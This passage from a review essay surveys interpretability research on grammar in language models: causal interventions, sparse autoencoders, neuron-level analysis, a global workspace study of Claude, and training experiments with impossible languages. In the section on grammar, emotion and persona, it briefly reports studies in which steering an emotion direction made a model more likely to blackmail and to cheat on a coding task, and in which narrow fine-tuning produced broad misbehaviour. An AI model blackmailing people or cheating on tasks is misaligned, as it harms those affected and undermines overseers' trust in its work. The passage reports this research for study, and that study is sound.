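Finally, they ran GPT-2 on 100,000 short extracts from old books and measured where each fell along one of the directions at the word "and". Extracts such as "crept up and stolen" fell near the acceptable phrases, and "meat and bread" and "books and papers" fell near the unacceptable ones. Words with related meanings also separated along this direction, with "to" and "for" at the acceptable end and "or" and "nor" at the other. Boguraev and Mahowald suggest that the model represents two kinds of "and", one that connects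 stages of an event and one that lists things. Andrew Kehler had proposed a similar distinction for people in 2002.

This last step is suggestive but weak. In the unacceptable test phrases, such as "baked cookies and won", "and" tends to follow a noun, as it does in "meat and bread", so the direction may partly detect the word before "and". Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they can't rule out surface cues such as whether the first verb has an object. Simple word vectors for the first verb phrase were also enough for them to predict, with 100% accuracy, which of the 16 training phrases were acceptable.

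The researchers took their contrast from Ross's ban. Their results fit a graded constraint that depends on the meaning of the phrases, and don't support the ban as an absolute rule for these models. Several linguists already favoured a graded constraint of this kind for people.

### The same grammar in different languages

Linguists use categories such as "subject" and "plural" to compare languages with different words and endings. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) asked whether models similarly share mechanisms across languages. For example, they might learn a direction from "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", then apply it to the Italian equivalents and see whether the verb changed from "è" to "sono".

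They tested 15 languages, four models with 1 to 3.4 billion weights, and three constructions: number agreement, pronoun gender, and filler-gap sentences. Not every language was tested on every construction, since Chinese verbs, for example, don't agree in number. Directions transferred between languages significantly better than to meaningless labels or to a different construction. They also mostly worked with new grammatical continuations, which makes it less likely that DAS had simply learned to translate "is" into "è".

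Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar at all nine sentence positions the researchers analysed. They measured similarity with a standard database of syntactic features. In their English study, common constructions tended to be better sources of transfer, so they expected languages with more training data to be better sources too. They found only weak evidence for this. Transfer was strongest both to and from languages whose grammar resembled that of many others, although these correlations are based on only 7 to 13 languages.

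The results support using the same grammatical categories across languages, and they indicate that languages share the underlying mechanism to varying degrees. The reason for the sharing is less clear, because languages with similar grammar also tend to have related words and shared tokens, and the study could not separate these effects. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts. The results also don't help decide whether human languages resemble each other because of innate constraints or because people use them for similar purposes.

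### Whether the method can find anything

DAS searches for a direction that fits the hypothesis, so it might find one even if the hypothesis is false. In the general form of the method, a function transforms the model's vector, the researchers swap part of the result, and the inverse function turns it back into a vector the model can use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the function can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it, under fairly mild assumptions.

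The proof relies mainly on two facts: a network's vectors usually differ for every input, and every possible answer can be produced by some vector. A complicated enough function can therefore identify which sentence each vector came from and act as a lookup table, taking a pair of sentences and returning a vector that makes the network give the answer the hypothesis predicts. The function then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

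They demonstrated this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They hypothesized that the model records the order in which the names appear. Flexible functions matched this algorithm perfectly even in Pythia models with random weights, which have learned nothing about English.

One reply is to allow only simple functions. With linear functions, the match in the same experiment was close to perfect only once the model had finished training, and it roughly followed the model's accuracy. The proof doesn't apply to the experiments on agreement, fillers and islands, because they used a single direction, which is an even stricter limit. But the restriction assumes that models encode grammar in this simple way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the assumption by noting that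 nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained LLM. This supports the assumption only modestly, because most researchers had searched with linear methods.

Linear functions can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested a rule that no competent speaker of English follows, which is that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how a search could appear to find it. Suppose the first number in a model's vector is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and nothing later in the network reads it. The second number controls the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above. Both subjects are singular, so their vectors are

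man: (−1, −0.3) and woman: (1, −0.3).

If we now use the diagonal direction *a* = (0.71, 0.71), with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the intervention adds (1, 1) to the base. This gives (0, 0.7), and the model switches to "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb. This happens because the diagonal direction combines a coordinate that distinguishes the inputs with a different one that changes the output.

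In a real Pythia model, a single direction had some effect of this kind, and a slightly more flexible linear function had a strong effect. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found another in arithmetic, where the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to have a feature for carrying the one in sums such as 27 + 64, and changing it altered the answer by ten, as predicted. But removing the feature only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%.

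To recognise parasites, they move a sentence's vector to many points in the space that the function has found, and map which output each point produces. For genuine number agreement, sentences already lie in the region that produces the verb form matching their subject, whether singular or plural. With the false gender rule, masculine and feminine sentences lie apart from each other, but along a line that doesn't lead from one output region to the other.

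*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about the related danger that an intervention can create activations unlike any the network normally produces. Studying the altered model may then reveal little about the ordinary one.

Control labels reveal some of these failures, as they did for DAS in CausalGym, and testing on new material reveals others. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the flexible functions failed on test sentences with names that were not in the training sentences, so they had probably memorised names. Kumon and Yanaka similarly tested DAS on new words and new sentence patterns, and the directions it found failed to generalise even for the simplest filler-gap sentences. Activation patching, which involves no training, gave much the same results on old and new material.

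That failure casts some doubt on the finer details of the earlier filler-gap study, such as the effects of animacy and frequency, which rest on DAS. Its main conclusion is safer, because patching found a shared mechanism for the same seven constructions. The island study relied on DAS alone for its evidence about mechanisms. It subtracted the effects of control labels and tested phrases outside the training set, but its distinction between two kinds of "and" still needs confirmation by another method.

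## Features and circuits found without a prior theory

Researchers who look for a plural subject inside a model have to know what a plural subject is before they start. AI laboratories have mostly worked in the opposite order, breaking a model's activations into parts, seeing when each part is active, and only then naming it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, interpretability researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, compare this work to biology rather than engineering. If linguists' categories are wrong for language models, a method that doesn't start from them might still find the right ones.

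### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with. In a transformer, a neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes in its second step, after attention. Early results were discouraging. In the most famous case, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons and uses each neuron in many combinations.

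Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers use to undo this mixing. An SAE is a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It learns a set of directions, *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + …

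No *a*<sub>j</sub> can be negative, and most should be zero. In its basic version, training minimises

‖*x* − Σ *a*<sub>j</sub>*f*<sub>j</sub>‖² + λ Σ *a*<sub>j</sub>,

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second discourages the SAE from using many directions at once.

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and the SAE has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can represent the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. The penalty is 2.8λ when it uses the first two directions and 2λ when it uses the third, so training favours the third. That direction is a "feature", although no single neuron corresponds to it.

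The features the SAE finds have no names. To name one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active, and a person or another language model writes a short description of what those passages have in common.

Researchers choose λ and the number of directions, and both choices affect which features the SAE learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists splitting and instability among the known problems. A larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones, and two SAEs that start from different random weights may learn different features from the same activations. An SAE therefore gives one of several possible lists of a model's concepts.

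### From features to a circuit

A list of active features doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. Anthropic's attribution graphs address this. The researchers first replace the second step of each layer with sparse features, which they have trained to produce the same output. They then fix the attention weights at the values the model computed for one particular prompt. This makes the input to each feature *k* a simple sum,

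input(*k*) = Σ *a*<sub>j</sub> · *w*<sub>jk</sub>, summed over earlier features *j*,

plus the direct effects of the prompt's tokens and a remainder for what the features fail to capture. Each term is one arrow in the graph, from feature *j* to feature *k*. A program deletes the weak arrows, and the researchers group and label the features that remain.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located and answers "Austin". The graph showed two steps behind this answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not predict.

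The graph has the same form as the psychologists' explanation of why people react more slowly to "a canary can fly", which is that they need an extra step from canary to bird. Researchers could build the graph without assuming those steps, although they had to choose a question that requires two steps.

The method is slow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months, and to describing models at "different levels of abstraction".

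### The return to single neurons

An SAE is a model of a model, so researchers can mistake its errors for facts about the network underneath. Studying the network's own neurons would avoid this. The second step of a layer is already a sum of the kind an SAE produces,

output = *s*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where *s*<sub>j</sub> is the activation of neuron *j* and *v*<sub>j</sub> is a vector that stays the same for every input. If only a few neurons matter at a time, and each has an understandable job, there may be little need for an SAE. In January 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons were as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs, and traced circuits directly through them.

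In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that the field had misread its original evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had seemed interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the model with modern improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were interpretable.

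Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Many apparent mixtures of functions can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

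A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports more systematic tests on a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because a description such as "Colorado" rules out most random passages. In a harder test, the researchers used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, and the simulated activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

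In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published related work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. Facts depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

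A circuit in a large model could consist of understandable neurons and still have too many of them for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss in each. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold.

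Researchers may still want trained tools for practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The neuron results weaken one argument for doing without theory, that networks arrange concepts too arbitrarily for any human category to fit their parts. They also let researchers examine those parts without first training a substitute. But researchers still have to label the neurons, as they do the features of an SAE.

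### Where theory enters anyway

Suppose a neuron or a feature is most active on "keys", "cats" and "cabinets". Three names fit: "word ending in -s", "grammatically plural noun" and "more than one thing". To choose between them, researchers need words that separate them:

| Word | Ends in -s | Grammatically plural | More than one thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | yes | yes | yes |
| bus | yes | no | no |
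| children | no | yes | yes |
| scissors | yes | yes | no |
| furniture | no | no | yes |

If the feature is active on "keys", "children" and "scissors" but not on "bus" or "furniture", the grammatical name is the best of the three. Someone who had never distinguished grammatical number from the number of objects would have no reason to test "scissors". Ordinary text contains many more words like "keys", so the most active passages may not show which name is best either. Shone and Dunlap point out that explanations of neurons have changed when researchers used a different dataset to find the passages.

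Researchers also have to decide what counts as one concept. A linguist would say that the two Johns share a name but refer to different people. The neuron that adds "John" therefore has one function if we count the words it produces, and two if we count the people it represents. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on such decisions, including whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing, but doubts that this matters much and thinks the reason things share a neuron is more important.

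Tigges and colleagues cite the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who argued in 1985 that similarity alone can't explain why things belong to one category. Even plums and lawnmowers have any number of properties in common, such as weighing less than ten tonnes, so a category also depends on a theory of which similarities matter. Tigges and colleagues therefore classify a neuron's activity mainly by the other neurons that drive it and use its output, and only secondarily by the similarity of the texts where it is active. This criterion is better for explaining a mechanism because it depends on what the network does with the neuron. It still requires a judgement about when two roles are similar enough to count as the same.

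### Grammar, emotion and persona

Researchers have applied categories from several human sciences to features found this way. The important question is whether changing a feature has the effect its name implies.

In 2025 Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues trained SAEs on two open models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and looked for features that matched grammatical number, gender and tense across many languages. When they switched off the features shared across languages, a classifier's accuracy at recognising these categories fell to near chance. As a causal test, they changed the features while a model was translating, and the grammar of the translation changed as predicted. These results agree with the cross-language transfer that Boguraev and colleagues found using distributed alignment search, a method that has to start with a hypothesis.

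Anthropic reported a similar result for meaning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active. Replacing the oppositeness features with synonym features made the model give a synonym in each language.

Features for emotions are harder to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2026 finding directions in Claude for a range of emotions. Adding the direction for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on a programming task it couldn't solve. A model trained on many novels will have some representation of desperate people, so the direction itself is unsurprising. Its effect on programming is more informative, because a feature that only made the model write about despair would not obviously make it cheat. The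 result supports "desperation" as a description of what the direction does, but it doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used the idea of a persona to explain why further training GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area made it misbehave in others. Using an SAE, they found a feature that had become more active after this training. It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced misbehaviour, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced misbehaviour. These results show that the feature affects behaviour, but they support its name less strongly, because "the way villains talk" would fit the same passages and predict many of the same effects.

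### A theory of consciousness applied to Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) makes the most elaborate use of a theory from cognitive science. Global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's work goes on in specialised processes without awareness. A small selection of information enters a shared "workspace", where many processes can use it, and people can then report it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that played the same role in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from the theory, beginning with one property of the workspace, that its contents are reportable, and then checking for the others.

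For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation at one position would change the vectors in the final layer, at that position and later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. The averages form a matrix *J*, and

scores = *W* · norm(*J* · *h*)

turns an activation *h* into a score for every token, where "norm" rescales the vector and *W* is the matrix the model normally uses for its final scores. The tokens with the highest scores are words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens and the part of the activations that it picks out the "J-space". It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer.

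Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, single out an experiment in which Claude read a passage in Spanish and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, Claude then said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, and named the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, see the same division between deliberate and automatic processing in people.

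Some of the match is built in, because the lens selects whatever affects the model's later words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore split the vector for each concept into a part inside the J-space, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They asked Claude to think of a sport, for example, and name it, and used each part separately to try to substitute another sport. The substitute was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they used the inside part, and in 5% when they made a change of equal size with the outside part.

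They also used the theory to predict that changing what a model would say should change how it behaves, if it reasons with the same representations it uses for reports. They tested this with a new kind of training, in which a model learned to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, and removing the new contents from the J-space largely undid the improvement. Few of the psychological labels that researchers have applied to models have led to a prediction this specific.

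In one experiment on grammar, Claude read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When it only had to continue the passage, it correctly chose "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, "adjective" or a related label appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage. Anthropic also reports that Claude still used correct grammar when the researchers blocked the J-space. Claude therefore seems to use grammatical categories in one form and name them in another, which is a further reason not to rely on a model's own account of its grammar.

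The researchers tested introspection by telling Claude that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asking what it detected. When they added the vector for "lightning" while Claude was reading the question, it reported lightning, but did not say the word earlier in its answer. This worked in most trials across a range of concepts. Claude's report therefore depended on an internal state, as the question required. But the researchers had supplied the start of the answer, in which Claude claimed to have detected a thought. When they supplied the same start without implanting anything, its most likely answer was "elephant", a word already in the J-space while it read the question. The experiment shows that Claude can report what is in the J-space, but is much weaker evidence that it can tell an implanted thought from one of its own.

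Dehaene and Naccache also describe where the theory doesn't fit. In the brain, information enters the workspace by "ignition", a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity that either happens or doesn't. Later analyses by Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude, whose J-space quickly settled on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence. Dehaene and Naccache want a direct test, such as showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast. The brain's workspace also depends on loops that sustain activity, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. In Marr's terms, the theory fits the J-space's function better than its mechanism. Neel Nanda has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

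### Dog bites man

Dehaene and Naccache noticed that most J-space directions are nearly inactive at any moment while a few are very active. They would expect this pattern from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. Cognitive scientists have long disputed whether a network can do that. The dispute matters here because a list of active features, however well named, doesn't show how the features combine.

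In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "The dog bit the man" can also understand "The man bit the dog". They called this property systematicity, and explained it by the two thoughts having the same parts in different places. A network that learns associations can learn to represent one sentence without being able to represent the other. They concluded that neural networks could explain thought only as the hardware for a system of symbols.

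Paul Smolensky answered that vectors can have structure too. Let "dog" be (1, 2) and "man" be (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) for both sentences, which loses the information about who bit whom. Smolensky's method first binds each word, the "filler", to its role in the sentence by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. If the agent role is (1, 1) and the patient role is (1, −1), then, with a bar between the two rows of each result,

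dog ⊗ agent = (1, 1 | 2, 2)

man ⊗ patient = (3, −3 | 1, −1).

The representation of the sentence is the sum of these products:

"The dog bit the man" = (4, −2 | 3, 1)

"The man bit the dog" = (4, 2 | 3, −1).

The sentences now have different representations, and the words can be recovered from them. Multiplying each row by (½, ½) and adding gives the agent. For the first sentence the result is (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is "dog". For the second it is (3, 1), which is "man". Multiplying by (½, −½) recovers the patient in the same way. The vector for "dog" is the same in both roles, so a system that can build one sentence has what it needs to build the other.

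Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of such a sum are not really there. They argued that a symbol on a page can have effects, but once "dog" and "man" are combined into four numbers, only those numbers can affect what the network does next. It is fair to ask for evidence that the parts have effects, and researchers can now look for it in a language model.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (August 2026), Zhang and McCoy trained a program to predict a model's activation at the full stop of a sentence from a sum of filler-role products. The sentences, such as "the actor will see the chef", used 77 occupations and five verbs. The predictions explained over 60% of the variance for three language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and over 90% for models built to represent whole sentences.

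Zhang and McCoy then showed that several interpretability methods follow from this formula. A linear probe that finds the subject works like (½, ½) in the example. Each feature of an SAE can correspond to one product, such as "actor as subject". The theory identifies the filler shared by "actor as subject" and "actor as object", which would otherwise just be two entries in a long list.

Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the products affect behaviour. After "the actor will see the student", OLMo-2-13B should complete "the student will be seen by the" with "actor". Patching in activations from a matching prompt about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy used their formula to calculate the altered activations, replacing one product with another, and compared the effects with those of ordinary patching at every layer and position. The two sets of effects had a correlation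 above 0.999 in all three language models. This partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin, because changing one part of the sum had the effect that the theory predicts.

These results are better evidence that the contributions of subject, verb and object add up than that the same filler appears in different roles. In the patching experiment, the program had 128 numbers for each filler and four for each role, enough to give "actor as subject" and "actor as object" vectors with nothing in common. A good fit alone therefore can't show that the model reuses one vector for "actor". In an exploratory test more relevant to systematicity, Zhang and McCoy left some combinations of word and role out of the training data, and the program could still predict the activations for them. It could only do this if what it had learned about a word in one role also applied in another.

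Zhang and McCoy supplied the roles themselves. In all the sentences they used to fit the formula, the subject is also the agent and the first person mentioned, so the results can't show which of these the models represent. In a passive sentence such as "The man was bitten by the dog", the man is the subject and comes first, but the dog is the agent. Researchers could fit the formula to active and passive sentences together and test which set of roles better predicts the activations for new sentences.

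## Training experiments that vary the data

A network's training data can fit two rules, just as a researcher's test sentences can fit two descriptions. If every training sentence fits both rules, something other than the data must determine which one the network learns.

It is hard to tell from a finished model why it learned a particular grammatical rule. GPT-2 may form questions correctly because its training text contained many similar questions, or because it would have favoured the right rule even without them. As *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) points out, studies of models trained on ordinary text can't separate these explanations. Finding the attention heads involved doesn't help either, since the heads could be there in both cases. Researchers therefore train small networks from scratch on text they have designed or altered, then test them on sentences whose correct form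 that text doesn't determine.

These experiments reveal a network's inductive bias, which is its preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. For example, five points on a straight line also lie on countless wavy curves, so a person who draws the line has a bias towards simple shapes. A network's bias can come from its architecture, its training objective or the way training adjusts its weights.

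### Which word moves in a question

The classic test uses the two rules for moving an auxiliary verb to the front of an English question, one based on word order and one on hierarchical structure:

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
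| My walrus who doesn't sing does move | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

Only the last statement distinguishes the rules. Its first auxiliary, "doesn't", belongs to the clause about singing, while "does" belongs to the main clause.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained networks on 50,000 questions, all of the two ambiguous kinds, and 50,000 statements that the networks only had to copy. Some of the statements were like the last one in the table, so the training data included such sentences but never as questions. The researchers then had the networks turn new sentences of this kind into questions and checked the first word of each. A network that moves the first auxiliary scores 0%, and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary scores 100%.

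McCoy and colleagues tried this kind of test on recurrent networks in 2018, and Futrell and Mahowald report that those networks learned the rule based on word order. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* found the same for transformers. But in 2023, Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that transformers learned the hierarchical rule when training continued long after they had mastered the training examples. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that the networks that learned the hierarchical rule also had different training objectives from those that didn't.

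Take the second pair in the table. With punctuation and a marker that requests a question, the statement and question make 21 tokens, and the question is the last ten. Ordinary language modelling minimises

−Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens), summed over *i* = 1 to 21.

The unsuccessful transformers were trained with a sequence-to-sequence objective, which includes only the terms from *i* = 12 to 21, so they had to predict the question but not the statement.

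Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, and only language modelling consistently led networks to learn the hierarchical rule. On English questions, it averaged about 75% over five runs, with some runs reaching 100%. No other objective averaged more than 60%, even when the researchers varied the network's depth, width and number of heads. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule from language modelling but not from the sequence-to-sequence objective, so the effect doesn't depend on the transformer's architecture.

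Another task tested subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet". The networks were trained only on sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims", where the subject and the nearest noun take the same verb form. When they had to continue phrases such as "my zebras by the yak", the language models mostly preferred "swim", which agrees with the subject.

It may seem odd that having to predict more words leads to a more sophisticated rule. Ahuja and colleagues explain it with a Bayesian comparison of grammars:

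P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) · P(grammar),

where simpler grammars have a higher prior probability, P(grammar). If the only task is to choose the first word of a question, moving the first auxiliary is the simpler rule. But a model of whole sentences has to capture many relations between words, and one hierarchical grammar may do this more briefly than a separate word-order rule for each relation. In versions of the agreement task, transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar was the more probable one, and failed to in a case where the word-order grammar was. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation and doesn't show how training arrives at the simpler grammar.

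The researchers also examined a partly trained network that scored 30% on the new questions. By switching off some of its 48 attention heads, they found a smaller network that scored 100%. Switching off a different selection left one that scored 0% but still handled the ambiguous sentences perfectly. The same procedure found neither in networks with random weights, so the procedure probably didn't create the rules. Both smaller networks persisted for most of training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule. A researcher who found only the word-order heads would have described a real part of the network but wrongly predicted what the finished network does.

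When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a word-order network inside.

### Languages that people couldn't learn

Another way to study a network's biases is to ask whether it finds human languages easier to learn than languages that people supposedly can't learn. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT and similar programs learn both "with equal facility". Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by training GPT-2 networks from scratch on altered versions of English. They changed the text in several ways:

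- They put the tokens of each sentence in a random order.
- They reordered them in a way that depended only on the sentence's length.
- They shuffled them within windows of three, five or ten tokens.
- They reversed the whole sentence, or everything after a random point.
- They marked whether a verb was singular or plural, but put the marker four words (or four tokens) after the verb. "They clean P his very messy bookshelf" became "They clean his very messy bookshelf P".

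They used perplexity to measure how well each network had learned. A network's perplexity is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

All these changes except random order are reversible. An ideal learner that knew the rule would give each altered sentence the same probability as the original, so its perplexity would be the same. Any difference in perplexity must therefore come from the learner. Random order is harder even for an ideal learner, because ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, and specifying one of them takes about 21.8 bits.

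English was the easiest to learn. Random order was the hardest, followed by reordering by length and then the windows. Larger windows were harder than smaller ones. The differences were much smaller for reversed sentences and minimal for displaced markers.

Kallini and colleagues also ran interchange interventions on the networks that had learned the verb markers. The subject's number affected the prediction first through the activations at the subject, then, from about the third layer, through those at the last token before the marker. This was true whether the marker came immediately after the verb or four places later, though the network with the English-like rule reached nearly 100% on this test sooner. A network can therefore use much the same mechanism for a rule found in no human language as for ordinary agreement, and finding a clear agreement mechanism in a model is not evidence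 that the model is biased toward human grammar.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the results support Chomsky. Random order leaves no word order to learn, and reordering by length creates a different scrambled language for each sentence length, so the difficulty of both is unsurprising. They give more weight to the finding that networks learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

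Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored the original experiment, reply that every altered language was harder to learn than English. They also argue that studying a model can show which biases help with language, even if the model can learn other things. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an "impossible" variant of Italian about as accurately as real Italian.

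The reply is right about the ranking, but the criticism of the two hardest languages is also strong. Text reordered by length is in principle as predictable as English, so the network's difficulty with it reveals a bias. But the reordering rule is so complicated that almost any learner would probably have the same bias.

In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) identifies a different problem with the displaced markers. The English-like marker is next to the verb and the counted one is not, so the comparison does not separate the effect of counting from that of distance. A fairer test would use two distant markers, one placed by counting words and the other by phrase structure, for example after the verb's whole object. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*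 (2025) adds that Hunter's objection leaves open whether models, like people, handle phrase-based rules better than counting.

Replications in other languages have produced conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 networks on text with matching content in 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language had lower perplexity than all nine altered versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words lowered perplexity slightly, but not significantly. But perplexity didn't separate real languages from impossible ones in general. For example, English shuffled in groups of three had lower perplexity than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

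Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier for the networks to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In seven of the nine languages, the networks did at least as well when the first and third words were swapped, as in "Ideas green colorless sleep furiously". Ziv and colleagues used a different tokenizer and training schedule from the earlier studies, and they accept that this could have changed the direction of the results. They also argue, reasonably, that a real preference for human languages shouldn't be so fragile.

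### Locality and low sensitivity

Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, treat both the matches and the mismatches as clues to the networks' actual biases. One proposed bias is information locality. In human languages, words that help predict each other tend to be close together. For example, English speakers say "big brown box" rather than "brown big box", and "brown" and "box" predict each other better than "big" and "box" do. Kallini and colleagues think GPT-2 has a similar preference because it was trained to predict the next token.

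This would explain why larger shuffling windows were harder, which Yang and colleagues also found. It would also explain why reversing a whole sentence did so little harm, since reversal keeps every pair of words the same distance apart. Ziv and colleagues found the least support for a human-like bias when they fully reversed sentences or swapped two words, and both changes leave most distances unchanged. Together, these experiments support a bias towards locality better than a bias towards human languages as such.

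The other proposal is low sensitivity. A rule is sensitive if small changes to the input often change the answer. For a row of ten 0s and 1s, the rule "contains an odd number of 1s" is as sensitive as possible, because changing any digit changes the answer. The rule "starts with a 1" is much less sensitive, because only the first digit matters. Futrell and Mahowald describe work by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin on why transformers rarely learn highly sensitive rules. A transformer can represent such a rule, but a slight change to its weights produces a less sensitive one, so training is unlikely to end with the sensitive rule. Human languages rarely use sensitive rules either. No known language accepts a word only if it contains an odd number of some sound, and people struggle to work out whether someone who is "not not not not not not wearing a tie" is wearing one.

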